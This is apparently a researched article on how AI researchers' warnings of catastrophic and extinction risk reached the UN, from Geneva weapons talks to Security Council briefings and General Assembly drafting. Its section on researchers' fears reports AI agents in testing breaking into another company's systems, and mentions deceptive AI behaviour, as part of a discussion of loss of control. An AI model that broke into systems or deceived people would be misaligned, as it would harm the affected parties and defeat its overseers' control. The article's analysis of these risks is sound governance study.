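# AI researchers' warnings of catastrophic risk at the United Nations

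## How scientists reach UN bodies, and how to tell whether they changed a text

Since the 2010s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have told United Nations bodies that advanced AI could escape human control, and some have added that it could cause human extinction. They have spoken at talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons and before the Security Council in New York, and a few have joined expert panels that write for the UN's member states. The warnings may have changed what the UN wrote or did, or the UN may only have recorded them as one view among many. States do not have to put a researcher's warning in writing, even a warning of human extinction given to the Security Council.

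A headline that says "the UN warns" may refer to a speech, an expert report or a text that governments negotiated. A speech commits only the speaker, so the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, can repeat a scientist's warning without asking any government. Experts who write a report for the UN are themselves responsible for its content. Only a negotiated text, meaning a resolution, compact or statement whose wording states agree or vote on, shows what governments have accepted.

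### What the researchers fear

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting social collapse, whether from people misusing AI or from an AI system acting on its own. Extinction risk is the catastrophic risk that humanity dies out. UN speakers often say "existential", usually to mean extinction but sometimes more loosely. Loss of control concerns people's power over an AI system, not the number of deaths. The Scientific Panel, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses the term for any situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

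The worry usually starts with misalignment. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, rather than writing its goals in line by line, so it may end up pursuing something they or its users did not intend. This is a nuisance in a weak system but could be much worse in one that can plan and act over long periods. Almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody switches the system off, so a capable system with the wrong goal might hide what it is doing or resist correction. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, told UN News (2026) of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behaviour". In the United Nations release, Bengio says people can lose control of a system when its goal is misaligned, it is skilled enough to act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents this. He says all three conditions came together in summer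 2026. That summer, AI agents (systems that work towards a goal with tools and little supervision) being tested at the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

The claim that this could lead to extinction needs a further, more speculative argument, because a system would need both the means to overpower people and some reason to do it. The Panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI agents will stay controllable.

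Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject this framing. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, they read the same break-in as a failure of corporate oversight and argue that talk of "loss of control" makes company misconduct look like a technical mystery. If they are right, diplomats who leave loss of control out of a UN resolution may be correctly omitting a bad diagnosis.

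### Five ways in

Scientists reach the UN most visibly through the Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for peace and security. Rule 39 of its procedure lets it invite UN officials and "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose". These guests, called briefers, do not vote or take part in drafting. The country that holds the Council's presidency usually initiates the invitation. According to *The UN Security Council Handbook*, by the research organisation Security Council Report, the presidency passes each month to the next member in English alphabetical order, and its holder usually adds events that it considers especially important. Security Council Report (2023) notes that any member may propose a briefer, although the presidency often does. The search can be quite informal. UN Women's *Security Council Member States Quick Reference Guide* (2026) describes an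 anonymised case in which one presidency's diplomats asked an outside organisation with Council experience for help, and they picked the speaker together.

Members can object, and then the Council votes. An invitation needs nine votes, and the five permanent members have no veto. *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer* (Sievers and Daws, 2020) describes a vote in October 2020, when Russia held the presidency and proposed José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, for a meeting on Syria. Britain and five other members objected that Bustani had left the job long before the Syrian chemical weapons case began. The proposal got three votes in favour and six against, with six abstentions, and the Russian ambassador then read out Bustani's remarks as part of Russia's own statement. Sievers and Daws count only two earlier votes that turned down an invitation explicitly proposed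 under rule 39, in 1981 and 2018. A researcher's appearance in the chamber therefore shows that at least one government wanted the speech and the others let it go ahead, but it is poor evidence that the Council agreed with any of it.

Members of the UN Security Council control the drafting of its texts. The Council's guide to working methods, *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), provides for "penholders", one or more members who start and run the drafting of a text. The guide recommends that each briefer speak for no more than 15 minutes at formal meetings. It lists a "briefing" and an "adoption" as separate kinds of meeting. At a briefing, guests speak and members may reply, but the meeting can end without anyone having drafted a text. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto.

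A scientist can also sit on a board that the Secretary-General appoints. The main example is the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which worked from 2023 to 2024. Unlike scientists who only brief a UN body, the experts on such a board write the report themselves. But their advice goes to the Secretary-General, and states can ignore it.

Governments have a say in who sits on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Under General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The members write their own reports, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. But states limited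 the mandate to "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" work and excluded military AI. The Panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) also describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement, so a Panel report may well present a warning as one position among several.

States hold the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The diplomat chairing the talks can invite experts to present, and governments and campaign groups bring their own. States negotiate the outcome by consensus. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to how the Assembly and other UN conferences take decisions, says that every delegation has the equivalent of a veto where rules or traditions exclude voting.

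Finally, anyone can sign an appeal from outside the UN. No UN body chooses the signatories, and the organisers write the appeal but have no control over the UN's text. Some appeals go to the public, others straight to the people drafting a resolution. In spring 2025, outside groups responded to the first draft of resolution 79/325 while states were negotiating it. ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025) is a letter on that draft from a group of organisations and individuals to the diplomats in charge. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) set proposed edits beside the draft clause by clause. The Oxford Martin School AI Governance Initiative (2025) adapted a white paper of recommendations to fit the same draft.

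### How the General Assembly drafts a resolution

Resolution 79/325 is a convenient case to follow because most of its drafts are public. Only a member state or the president of the Assembly can formally submit a draft resolution. For large negotiations, the president often appoints ambassadors as co-facilitators to run the talks. Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel* records that Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain were chosen for this one.

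The filtering began before there was a draft. On 28 February, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated an "elements paper". They based it on contributions from states while "considering" a consultation with outside groups, and included only points on which they saw "broad convergence". A scientist's proposal would have needed support from several governments to be included, although the co-facilitators left room for other points in the draft that followed.

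That draft, the "zero draft", came on 19 March. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, dates four revisions to 15 May, 4 June, 24 June and 17 July. With the June text, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández explained that they had used member states' edits and, where states disagreed, their own "bridging proposals". In July they put the fourth revision under a silence procedure until one o'clock the next afternoon. Global Policy Forum (2020) describes how this procedure worked during the pandemic. A state that supported the text did nothing, and a single email of objection stopped it. The UN General Assembly record shows that the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August, but the wording differed from the July text, so at least one state had presumably objected.

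According to CADE, the third revision provided for a later Assembly resolution on AI governance, which states fought over. The fourth revision reduced this to a "declaration reflecting common understandings". The final text drops the declaration and says two co-chairs are to consult governments and "agree on common understandings", as an input to a review in 2027.

The United Nations guide *Drafting Resolutions* helps to explain why contested words get dropped. Delegates work through a text passage by passage, put square brackets round any words they cannot agree on, and come back to them on the next reading. To finish, they have to remove the brackets by accepting, changing or deleting the words. One formal objection is enough to block consensus, and the states promoting a resolution usually care more about passing it than about any particular word in it. "Extinction" is easy to trade away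 in these conditions because it sounds alarming and no government loses money or status when it is deleted.

A lone objector is weaker in New York than at the weapons talks in Geneva because the Assembly can vote, by simple majority on most questions. The United Nations guide points out that a delegation that holds out too long may lose both the vote and the concessions it had already won. But the preference for consensus is strong, and supporters of a text will often weaken it to avoid a vote they would win.

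Smaller deletions can be just as informative. In the zero draft, as ICC reproduces it, the Panel was to assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI. States had dropped "capabilities" by the second revision and never restored it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI nevertheless opens its first report by describing it as an assessment of AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities and risks.

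### Testing for influence

A reader can start checking whether a warning influenced a UN document by searching it for five terms: "extinction", "existential", "catastrophic", "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability) and "loss of control". The next step is to see whether the drafters assert the risk themselves, attribute it to some experts, or omit it.

Resolution 79/325 is an omission because it contains none of the five terms. Its nearest phrases are "risks", "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and "robust human oversight". The Panel's press release of September 2026 contains both of the other forms. Bengio's remark that "researchers have long warned" of loss of control is an attribution. The Panel speaks for itself when it finds that stopping one incident is "no assurance" that humans can keep AI agents under control. Its forty experts can assert this without committing any government.

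The position of a word in a resolution also matters. The opening clauses, called the preamble, give reasons, and the United Nations guide allows some vagueness there. The numbered clauses that follow contain states' decisions. A sentence about catastrophic risk in the preamble has value for those who want it, but it obliges nobody to act.

The second step, which is harder, is to look for evidence connecting the wording to the researcher. Successive drafts may show when a phrase was added, and the timing may fit a speech or a report, or rule it out. People who took part may say where the words came from. Without such evidence, a match between a scientist's language and a UN text proves very little, because diplomats constantly reuse language. Many Assembly resolutions differ only slightly from the previous year's, and United Nations (2018) guidelines require a draft that draws substantially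 on an older resolution to use it as the base text. For example, a researcher who called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI early in 2025 could have found the exact phrase in resolution 79/325 that August, but it was already in the title of an Assembly resolution of March 2024.

Comparing only two drafts can make restored wording look new. The zero draft in March 2025 included the term "evidence-based". The second revision (UN General Assembly, 4 June 2025) provided only for "scientific assessments" by the Panel, and the third (UN General Assembly, 24 June 2025) changed this to "evidence-based scientific assessments". A reader who compared only the two June drafts might credit the term to someone who intervened that month, such as a scientist who wrote a letter. The published drafts do not show who asked for it to be removed or restored.

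Some negotiations are better documented. Facilitators may circulate "compilation texts" that name the state or group behind each proposed change. These link a phrase to a delegation, but they don't show who had been talking to that delegation. Changes are harder to trace in the Security Council, because members agree to keep their private documents confidential. Often the only evidence left is what participants say afterwards, which is not fully reliable, since a campaigner has reason to claim credit for a phrase and a diplomat may prefer not to admit borrowing it.

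A warning can help bring about a meeting or a new institution even if none of the five terms appears in the text that creates it, because sponsors may leave out the alarming reason to get the institution created. The absence of those terms therefore doesn't show that the warning failed. But a claim that the warning helped needs the same evidence as a claim about wording, and arguably more, since governments had many other reasons to want a scientific panel on AI.

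## Before 2023: the first superintelligence briefings and the autonomous weapons talks

On 7 October 2015 two researchers spoke about superintelligence at UN headquarters in New York. In September 2017 the UN signed an agreement with the Netherlands to set up a centre for AI in The Hague. The order of these events alone does not show that the talks led to the centre.

The speakers were Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. In *AI safety at the United Nations*, Tegmark (2015) says the invitation was to speak "about how to avoid AI risk", but the event was mainly about national plans against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers. According to *CBRN National Action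 Plans* (2015), published by the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI), the institute and Georgia's diplomatic mission held the event and added a briefing on AI partly because terrorists might use autonomous systems to deliver CBRN materials. About 130 people from more than 65 countries came. It was a side event, held alongside the General Assembly's session, so there was no text to vote on.

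Gizmodo Australia, which misdates the event to 14 October, has the fuller account of what Bostrom said. Bostrom called superintelligence an existential risk, meaning one that threatens extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The central difficulty, Bostrom said, was the "control problem": the obvious solutions fail on closer examination, and people need a working one before they build the system. The Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015) adds Bostrom's comparison of human-caused risks with natural ones: "All the really big existential risks are in the anthropogenic category." Bostrom asked for a new research field, more mathematicians and computer scientists in it, and closer work between safety researchers and developers, none of which required a UN resolution.

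The dates don't support a strong link between the briefing and the centre. UNICRI dates its AI programme to early 2015, and UNICRI (2017) puts it in 2014, so the programme existed before Bostrom and Tegmark spoke. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), a set of slides by the UNICRI adviser Irakli Beridze, does list the discussion with both researchers and has one slide headed "An Existential Risk?". But UNICRI gave the centre the task of explaining the "risk-benefit duality" of AI. By the centre's fifth anniversary, UNICRI (2022) was describing work on justice, security and malicious use, so the organisers' original concern with misuse had lasted better than the control problem.

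### Russell's argument about numbers

Six months before the New York event, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, addressed the weapons talks in Geneva. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief when the talks were being set up, recalls in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons* that a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, had prompted the search for a forum. States had chosen the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the forum and first met on the subject in 2014. The early worry was that autonomous weapons would kill people by mistake, for example that a robot would shoot a child holding a toy gun.

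Russell spoke on 13 April 2015 at a meeting of 90 countries. The meeting heard 30 invited presenters in five days, according to *Report on Activities* (2015) by Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban autonomous weapons. Russell gives his own account in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022). He explained that an autonomous weapon is autonomous in the way a chess program is. People write the program and start it, and it then selects moves, or targets, that nobody chose in advance. Campaigners were saying that such weapons might be 20 to 30 years away, but Russell's robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops".

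Russell came to think that both sides were wrong to argue about targeting accuracy, and built a case on numbers instead:

1. Someone has to find a remotely piloted drone's target and fly the drone there, so an attacker can use only as many as there are people to operate them. As Russell told Zeta Alpha in an interview, autonomy removes this need and so allows very large swarms.
2. Without an operator or crew, the weapon can also be tiny. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, could kill a person at close range.
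3. Factories could make such machines very cheaply, and a shipping container could hold a million of them.
4. A few people could therefore launch a million at once. Each machine might kill only one person, but together they would be a weapon of mass destruction.

Russell adds that a swarm could kill selectively, targeting all the men of a city or the members of one ethnic group, and would leave buildings standing. An attacker could also escalate from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line, whereas using nuclear weapons does cross one. Russell calls the shipping container scenario speculative, and a million launches would not cause a million deaths if defenders could jam or destroy most of the swarm. Still, the first step of the argument seems right as arithmetic, and it does not depend on how well the machines tell soldiers from civilians.

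The argument was meant to appeal to governments' self-interest. Russell's precedent was Richard Nixon's decision to give up American biological weapons in 1969, after Nixon became convinced that cheap weapons of mass killing would make the United States less secure. In Geneva, though, Russell found he was popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela and unpopular with the Americans and British.

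### The replies

The American and British delegations generally argued that autonomy could make strikes more precise and so spare civilians. Russell answers that this holds only if armies use the new weapons much as they now use drones, not more often or against different targets. Britain also told the 2015 meeting that lethal autonomous weapons "do not exist and may never exist", and that existing law was enough to regulate them. Two invited lawyers, William Boothby and Eric Talbot Jensen, agreed with Britain about existing law and rejected a ban. China asked them what harm a ban would do. But China also thought it too early to say whether the weapons would be "conventional or WMD", so it took no position on Russell's main claim.

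Paul Scharre, who had helped write American policy on autonomous weapons, spoke in the same session as Russell. A campaigner who was there reported in The New Atlantis (2015) that Scharre took the danger of runaway escalation seriously but wanted states to negotiate "rules of the road" for armed systems. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations objects that a treaty would not bind states that stayed out, while those that joined would lose a technology that might decide a war.

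Robert Trager, a political scientist replying to Russell in Issues in Science and Technology, raises probably the hardest objection to answer. He argues that major powers could give up biological weapons because nuclear weapons did the same job better. Autonomous weapons, he argues, will probably do things no other weapon can, so major powers will keep them, and it makes more sense to stop the most advanced versions from spreading. If he is right, Russell cannot rely on biological weapons as a precedent, though swarms remain just as dangerous. Russell had already discussed a compromise with supporters and opponents of the weapons at a meeting Tegmark convened in 2019. It would have set a minimum size and explosive load, banning small anti-personnel weapons but letting major powers keep autonomous submarines and aircraft.

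### Open letters and "Slaughterbots"

After the 2015 meeting, supporters of a treaty decided that presentations were not enough. In July they published an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people signed. A second letter followed in 2017, and the Journal quotes its warning of wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend".

That November Russell and the Future of Life Institute brought a short film, "Slaughterbots", to the first formal meeting of government experts in Geneva. An arms manufacturer's chief executive shows off a tiny killer quadcopter in the film, and unknown attackers then use swarms of them against the US Congress and students. The film soon had millions of views. At the talks, by Russell's account, the Russian ambassador angrily asked, "Why are we discussing science fiction?", and said that such weapons could not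 exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell counters with the example of the Kargu, a Turkish drone about the size of a dinner plate, which was used against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, according to a 2021 UN report.

Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the meeting, told reporters that "the robots are not taking over the world" and warned against "emotionalising or dramatising" the issue. He was answering complaints about slow progress, not responding to the film "Slaughterbots". But his reply shows how easily people confused warnings about robots taking over with the warning in the film, where robots kill the people their owners want dead.

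### Control of a weapon and control of AI

Russell's swarm is a catastrophic risk because of how people could use it. The weapons would not have to be misaligned, and they would be more dangerous if they obeyed perfectly. A ban on them would do little about a general-purpose system that escaped its developers' control.

In Geneva, Russell mentioned the risk of losing control of AI only in passing. The New Atlantis quotes Russell's 2015 talk as citing "long-term concerns about the controllability of artificial intelligence" as a reason not to begin by arming it. Russell has complained that pictures of the Terminator made the public think of autonomous weapons as science fiction. A longer discussion of uncontrollable AI would probably have encouraged this, so there was a tactical reason to say little more. Loss of control did not become a main subject for Russell at the UN until a 2025 expert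 report on general AI.

The same campaigner reported that China's opening statement had cited Russell and the physicist Stephen Hawking on out-of-control "superintelligent" AI. If so, a permanent member of the Security Council repeated the researchers' warning at a UN meeting eight years before the Council took up AI. The evidence is thin, because the campaigner missed most of the opening statements, and Wareham's summary of the Chinese one mentions "cold-blooded killing" and the strategic balance but not superintelligence. China also spoke before Russell's session, so any citation must have been to earlier warnings, perhaps a 2014 article by Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

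The word "control" appears throughout the weapons documents, usually with a different meaning than in the researchers' warnings. In 2015, 18 of the 32 states in the opening debate took an interest in "meaningful human control", and Russia spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control" of weapons. They meant a person's power over targets and the use of force. Ireland came closer to the researchers' worry when it asked whether a weapon that learns might learn something its makers did not intend.

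### What states wrote

In 2019 the convention's members adopted eleven guiding principles. The principles hold that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. States should also consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons. This is the closest the principles come to Russell's argument, but it is weak evidence of influence because governments have the same worries about almost every weapon. Another principle discourages policymakers from treating the technology as if it were human.

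The next review conference, in December 2021, ended without progress. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. Supporters of such rules then turned to the General Assembly, where they could win a vote. Resolution 78/241 led to the Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2024), in which António Guterres repeated a call for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He had earlier called machines with the power to kill without human involvement "morally repugnant", the kind of moral argument Russell had expected to fail with the governments that mattered.

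The General Assembly backed resolutions by wide margins in 2024 and 2025. Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign is now called, counted 161 states in favor of the first, and 156 supported the second. The second resolution urged the Geneva talks to finish a set of draft elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), but it could not require negotiations.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the convention's expert group, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without further intervention. Russell explained the same idea in 2015, but he presented it as the UN's existing definition rather than as a proposal. The description applies regardless of how many machines one person can launch. Kane remembers Russell for explaining autonomy and patiently answering questions when few delegates knew the subject,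 and this is probably a fair measure of his influence. He helped diplomats understand the weapons, but they kept drafting in the terms of the laws of war.

Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that by August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate from the draft. The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, and the convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva that November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed opening treaty negotiations.

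*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the final night of the talks. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is partisan, but it is unusually precise. A clear majority had backed talks on a binding protocol. By Thursday evening, the key parts were all in square brackets. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text on the screen proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

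States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but acknowledged that Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year. Tegmark complained that states had found it "sufficient to just talk about the issue". Any text ready in 2028 will still be subject to the consensus rule.

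## Jack Clark and Zeng Yi at the Security Council, July 2023

The Geneva talks dealt with AI only as a weapon. On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI in general, and one of the two outside speakers told members that it could cause human extinction. No other speaker used the word "extinction", and the Council issued no text afterwards. The Secretary-General announced an expert board on AI at the meeting, but he had been planning it for some time.

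### Why Britain called the meeting

Britain held the Council's presidency that July and was preparing an international summit on AI safety for the autumn. Its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, said in PassBlue's *The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN* (2023) that Britain wanted a "serious discussion on the opportunities and risks of AI" and would invite the Secretary-General and two experts. AI had come up in earlier Council meetings on cybersecurity and peacekeeping technology, and at an informal one that China helped organise in 2021, but it had never been the sole subject of a formal meeting.

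Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023), published on 2 July, listed the expert guests as Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Kai-Fu Lee, co-founder of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. By 14 July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had replaced them. If Britain chose Zeng in the last two weeks before the meeting, it probably didn't plan the meeting around his warning. The forecast also said, "No outcome is anticipated."

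Before such a meeting, the presidency circulates a short background paper called a concept note. *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023) has the British note attached. The note says that "many leading experts" have warned that more general AI, which nobody had yet developed, could endanger humanity. This wording attributes the warning to the experts, and the note then turns immediately to biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction.

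The note put three questions to members: how they could promote safe and responsible AI while seizing its benefits for development; how the UN could use AI in its own peace work, and with what safeguards; and how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk of AI making conflicts worse. None of the questions required governments to address the experts' warning, and most governments did not address it.

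### Clark's case for testing

Both guests spoke by video. Clark began with the speed of progress, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Ten years earlier, DeepMind had taught an AI system to play Space Invaders. By 2023 developers were using the same techniques to beat military pilots in simulated combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design parts of computer chips. Such work takes powerful computers and a lot of data and money. Companies had all three, so Clark expected them to keep deciding what was built.

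Clark said AI systems are dangerous because people can misuse them and because they are unpredictable. A system that helps scientists understand biology may also help someone make a biological weapon. The systems are unpredictable because their developers do not understand how they work, which he compared to building engines without understanding combustion. Users find purposes that the developers never foresaw, and faults may appear in use that nobody noticed during development.

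Clark thought the small number of companies building these systems made matters worse. He asked members to think of AI as a kind of human labour sold at the speed of a computer, which keeps getting cheaper and more capable. Anyone who can sell a substitute for human labour gains political influence, so that influence would go to a handful of firms.

Clark's remedy was to make AI systems pass rigorous tests, as soldiers and emergency workers must. At the time there were no standards, or even agreed good practice, for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. Governments therefore struggled to hold developers to account, and companies knew far more than the officials they dealt with. Clark argued that regulation had to start from the ability to measure a particular capability or flaw, and would fail if it started from "grand policy ideas".

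This remedy is much smaller than the claim Clark opened with. He had told members his main point was that the world could not leave AI development solely to companies, and that governments should make it a shared endeavour. Better tests would help governments check what companies build, but companies would still build it. Clark also asked nothing of the Security Council or any other part of the UN.

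Clark did not mention extinction. He used none of the five terms in his speech or in the text he posted online, and the two versions differ by about 20 words. The closest he came was "chaotic or unpredictable behaviour", which he illustrated with subtle faults rather than a system that people could no longer stop.

Greg, a campaigner who wanted a global treaty against general AI, criticised this omission the next day in *Thoughts on yesterday's UN Security Council meeting on AI*. Greg estimated that extinction took up about 1 per cent of the meeting, or a little over a minute of its two hours and ten minutes, which looks about right for explicit mentions. Greg also argued that if scientists had thought the first atomic bomb had a significant chance of igniting the atmosphere, the plans for international control that followed would probably have been quite different. The comparison suggests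 that governments that hear mainly about misuse and testing will probably negotiate about those issues.

### A witness with something to sell

Anthropic sells AI models, so Clark had a commercial interest in how governments regulate them. The Associated Press report of the meeting, published by ClickOrlando as *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023), gave the sceptics' argument that rules cost money to follow, so they might favour rich companies that entered the market early, such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and push out smaller ones. Guterres had also sounded a little wary five weeks earlier. He told reporters that the people at the front of AI development were the first to call for regulation, but it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

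Clark did not answer this objection directly. He did name his own company's model, Claude, among those that "corporate interests" were developing, and he warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the firms it should regulate. The preface to his posted text, *AI Safety and Corporate Power* (Clark, 2023), goes further. He writes that many people in AI policy consider safety a higher priority than the concentration of power, but that he sees the two as linked. He argues that if the world solved safety but left AI in a few private hands, society might become so unstable that solving safety would not mean much.

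Clark, a company founder, was arguing against his own interest when he told governments not to leave AI to companies, which makes him more believable on that point. But he had no reply to the argument about cost. His advice to begin with measurement also suited an AI company quite well, since it set no limit on what the company could build while governments worked out how to test AI systems.

Zeng, who worked at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned the meeting about human extinction. Clark, of the AI company Anthropic, did not mention it. The meeting therefore does not fit some critics' suspicion that AI companies play up extinction to make their products seem powerful.

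### Zeng's two reasons

Zeng said he was giving a personal view, and much of it was about good uses of AI. He based his warnings on the argument that current systems, including generative AI, process information and seem intelligent but have no real understanding, so people cannot trust them as responsible agents. He therefore said that AI should not make life-and-death decisions. He also said that governments should not automate diplomacy, because a system might exploit human deception and distrust and so create "bigger or even catastrophic risks". He objected to chatbots saying "I think", since there is no "I" in them. He wanted people to have effective control of every weapon that uses AI, and said they do not have it if they are overloaded with information.

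Zeng then said that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. His first reason was that people have not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. He added that such a system would not even know what we mean by death and life. As worded in the official record, this reason applies to both periods, but Zeng then gave a separate reason for the long term, so he presumably meant the first mainly for the near term.

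The near-term argument is unusual because it requires only a manipulative tool that cannot understand what it is doing and people who act on its output, rather than a highly capable machine with aims of its own. Zeng did not explain how this would kill everyone. The rest of his speech suggests that the most likely route is deception between governments with nuclear weapons, but he would then have to show that the war would leave no survivors. His near-term argument therefore supports a warning of catastrophe better than a warning of extinction.

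Zeng's long-term concern was that people had given a superintelligence no practical reason to protect humankind, and he said that solving this might take decades. This differs slightly from the usual worry about misalignment, because on Zeng's account a superintelligence could be dangerous without a faulty goal if it had no reason to care what happens to people. His group's early research suggested that humans might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. He may have meant that a superintelligence would follow our example, but he did not say so, and it is far from obvious that it would.

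Zeng asked the Council to consider setting up a working group on AI for peace and security, which would cover near-term and long-term challenges. This was the only specific request either guest made to the Council. He thought experts could work more flexibly than the Council and agree more easily on scientific questions, and could then help members decide. He also wanted the UN to play the central role in a global framework for AI, and humans to keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons.

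None of the 15 members mentioned the working group. China's ambassador came closest, suggesting that the Council study how AI affects conflicts. Zeng had interests too, since a framework centred on the UN was also Beijing's stated preference. But the ambassador did not mention extinction, so Zeng was not simply repeating his government's speech when he raised it.

### What Guterres took from the warnings

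António Guterres, who spoke before both guests, warned of misuse in his own voice but attributed the warning about extinction to AI's creators. In his published text, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (Guterres, 2023), he says that terrorists, criminals or states using AI maliciously could cause "horrific levels of death and destruction". He also says that the creators of generative AI "themselves have warned" of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". Without saying that he believed this warning, he then said that anyone who failed to act on those risks would be neglecting a duty to present and future generations.

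Guterres had come closer to warning of loss of control in June than he did at the Council. At a press briefing that month (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*), he told reporters to take seriously the scientists who ranked AI with nuclear war as a threat to humanity, but insisted that this should not distract from the harm that hatred and lies online were already doing. When a reporter asked for his own assessment, he called the possible removal of human agency "the central question" and spoke of "a monster that nobody will be able to control".

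Guterres told the Council he welcomed calls from some states for a new UN body on AI. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites; the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for aviation; and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. The powers of these bodies differ so much that the comparison left open how much power the new one would have. He also said AI would be harder to govern than nuclear material because the public could already get hold of powerful models, AI tools cross borders almost without trace, and private companies lead the field.

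As Secretary-General António Guterres had said in June, only member states could create a UN agency for AI. But he could set up an advisory board himself, and he told the Council he was convening one to report by the end of the year on options for governing AI. He also repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and asked states to agree that humans must always control nuclear weapons.

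### The fifteen members

Only two members used any of the terms "catastrophic", "existential", "extinction", "superintelligence" or "loss of control" in their speeches. Mozambique used "catastrophic" and "existential", and Ecuador used "existential".

Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, said people were right to be cautious about AI that might no longer be safely controllable, and that some models had already shown abilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He said states should negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk. No other member linked a treaty to a threat of this size. Gonçalves did not say what evidence would be credible or who would judge it.

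Ecuador's ambassador used the word "existential" about robots in warfare. But he also described alignment, the problem researchers see in making sure AI will "serve us rather than destroy us", and called it the challenge ahead.

The search returns nothing from China, although its ambassador, Zhang Jun, made one of the clearest statements on the subject. He warned against letting AI run away "like a wild horse", said the world must prevent risks beyond human control, and wanted humankind to keep the ability to press a "pause button" at critical moments. Japan's minister wondered whether people had the self-discipline to control AI. Albania's ambassador mentioned warnings about the future of civilisation but attributed them to "some, more alarmist" voices.

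Five of the Council's 15 members raised the warning in some form, counting those that expressed the idea in other words. Mozambique and China described losing control as a real danger, Ecuador repeated the problem as researchers had described it, Japan mentioned it briefly, and Albania attributed it to others. The ten that left it out included the United States, France and Britain, whose foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said only that companies should help to minimise "the risks to humanity". Ghana, also among the ten, warned of weapons outside human control, which is part of the Geneva debate on such weapons.

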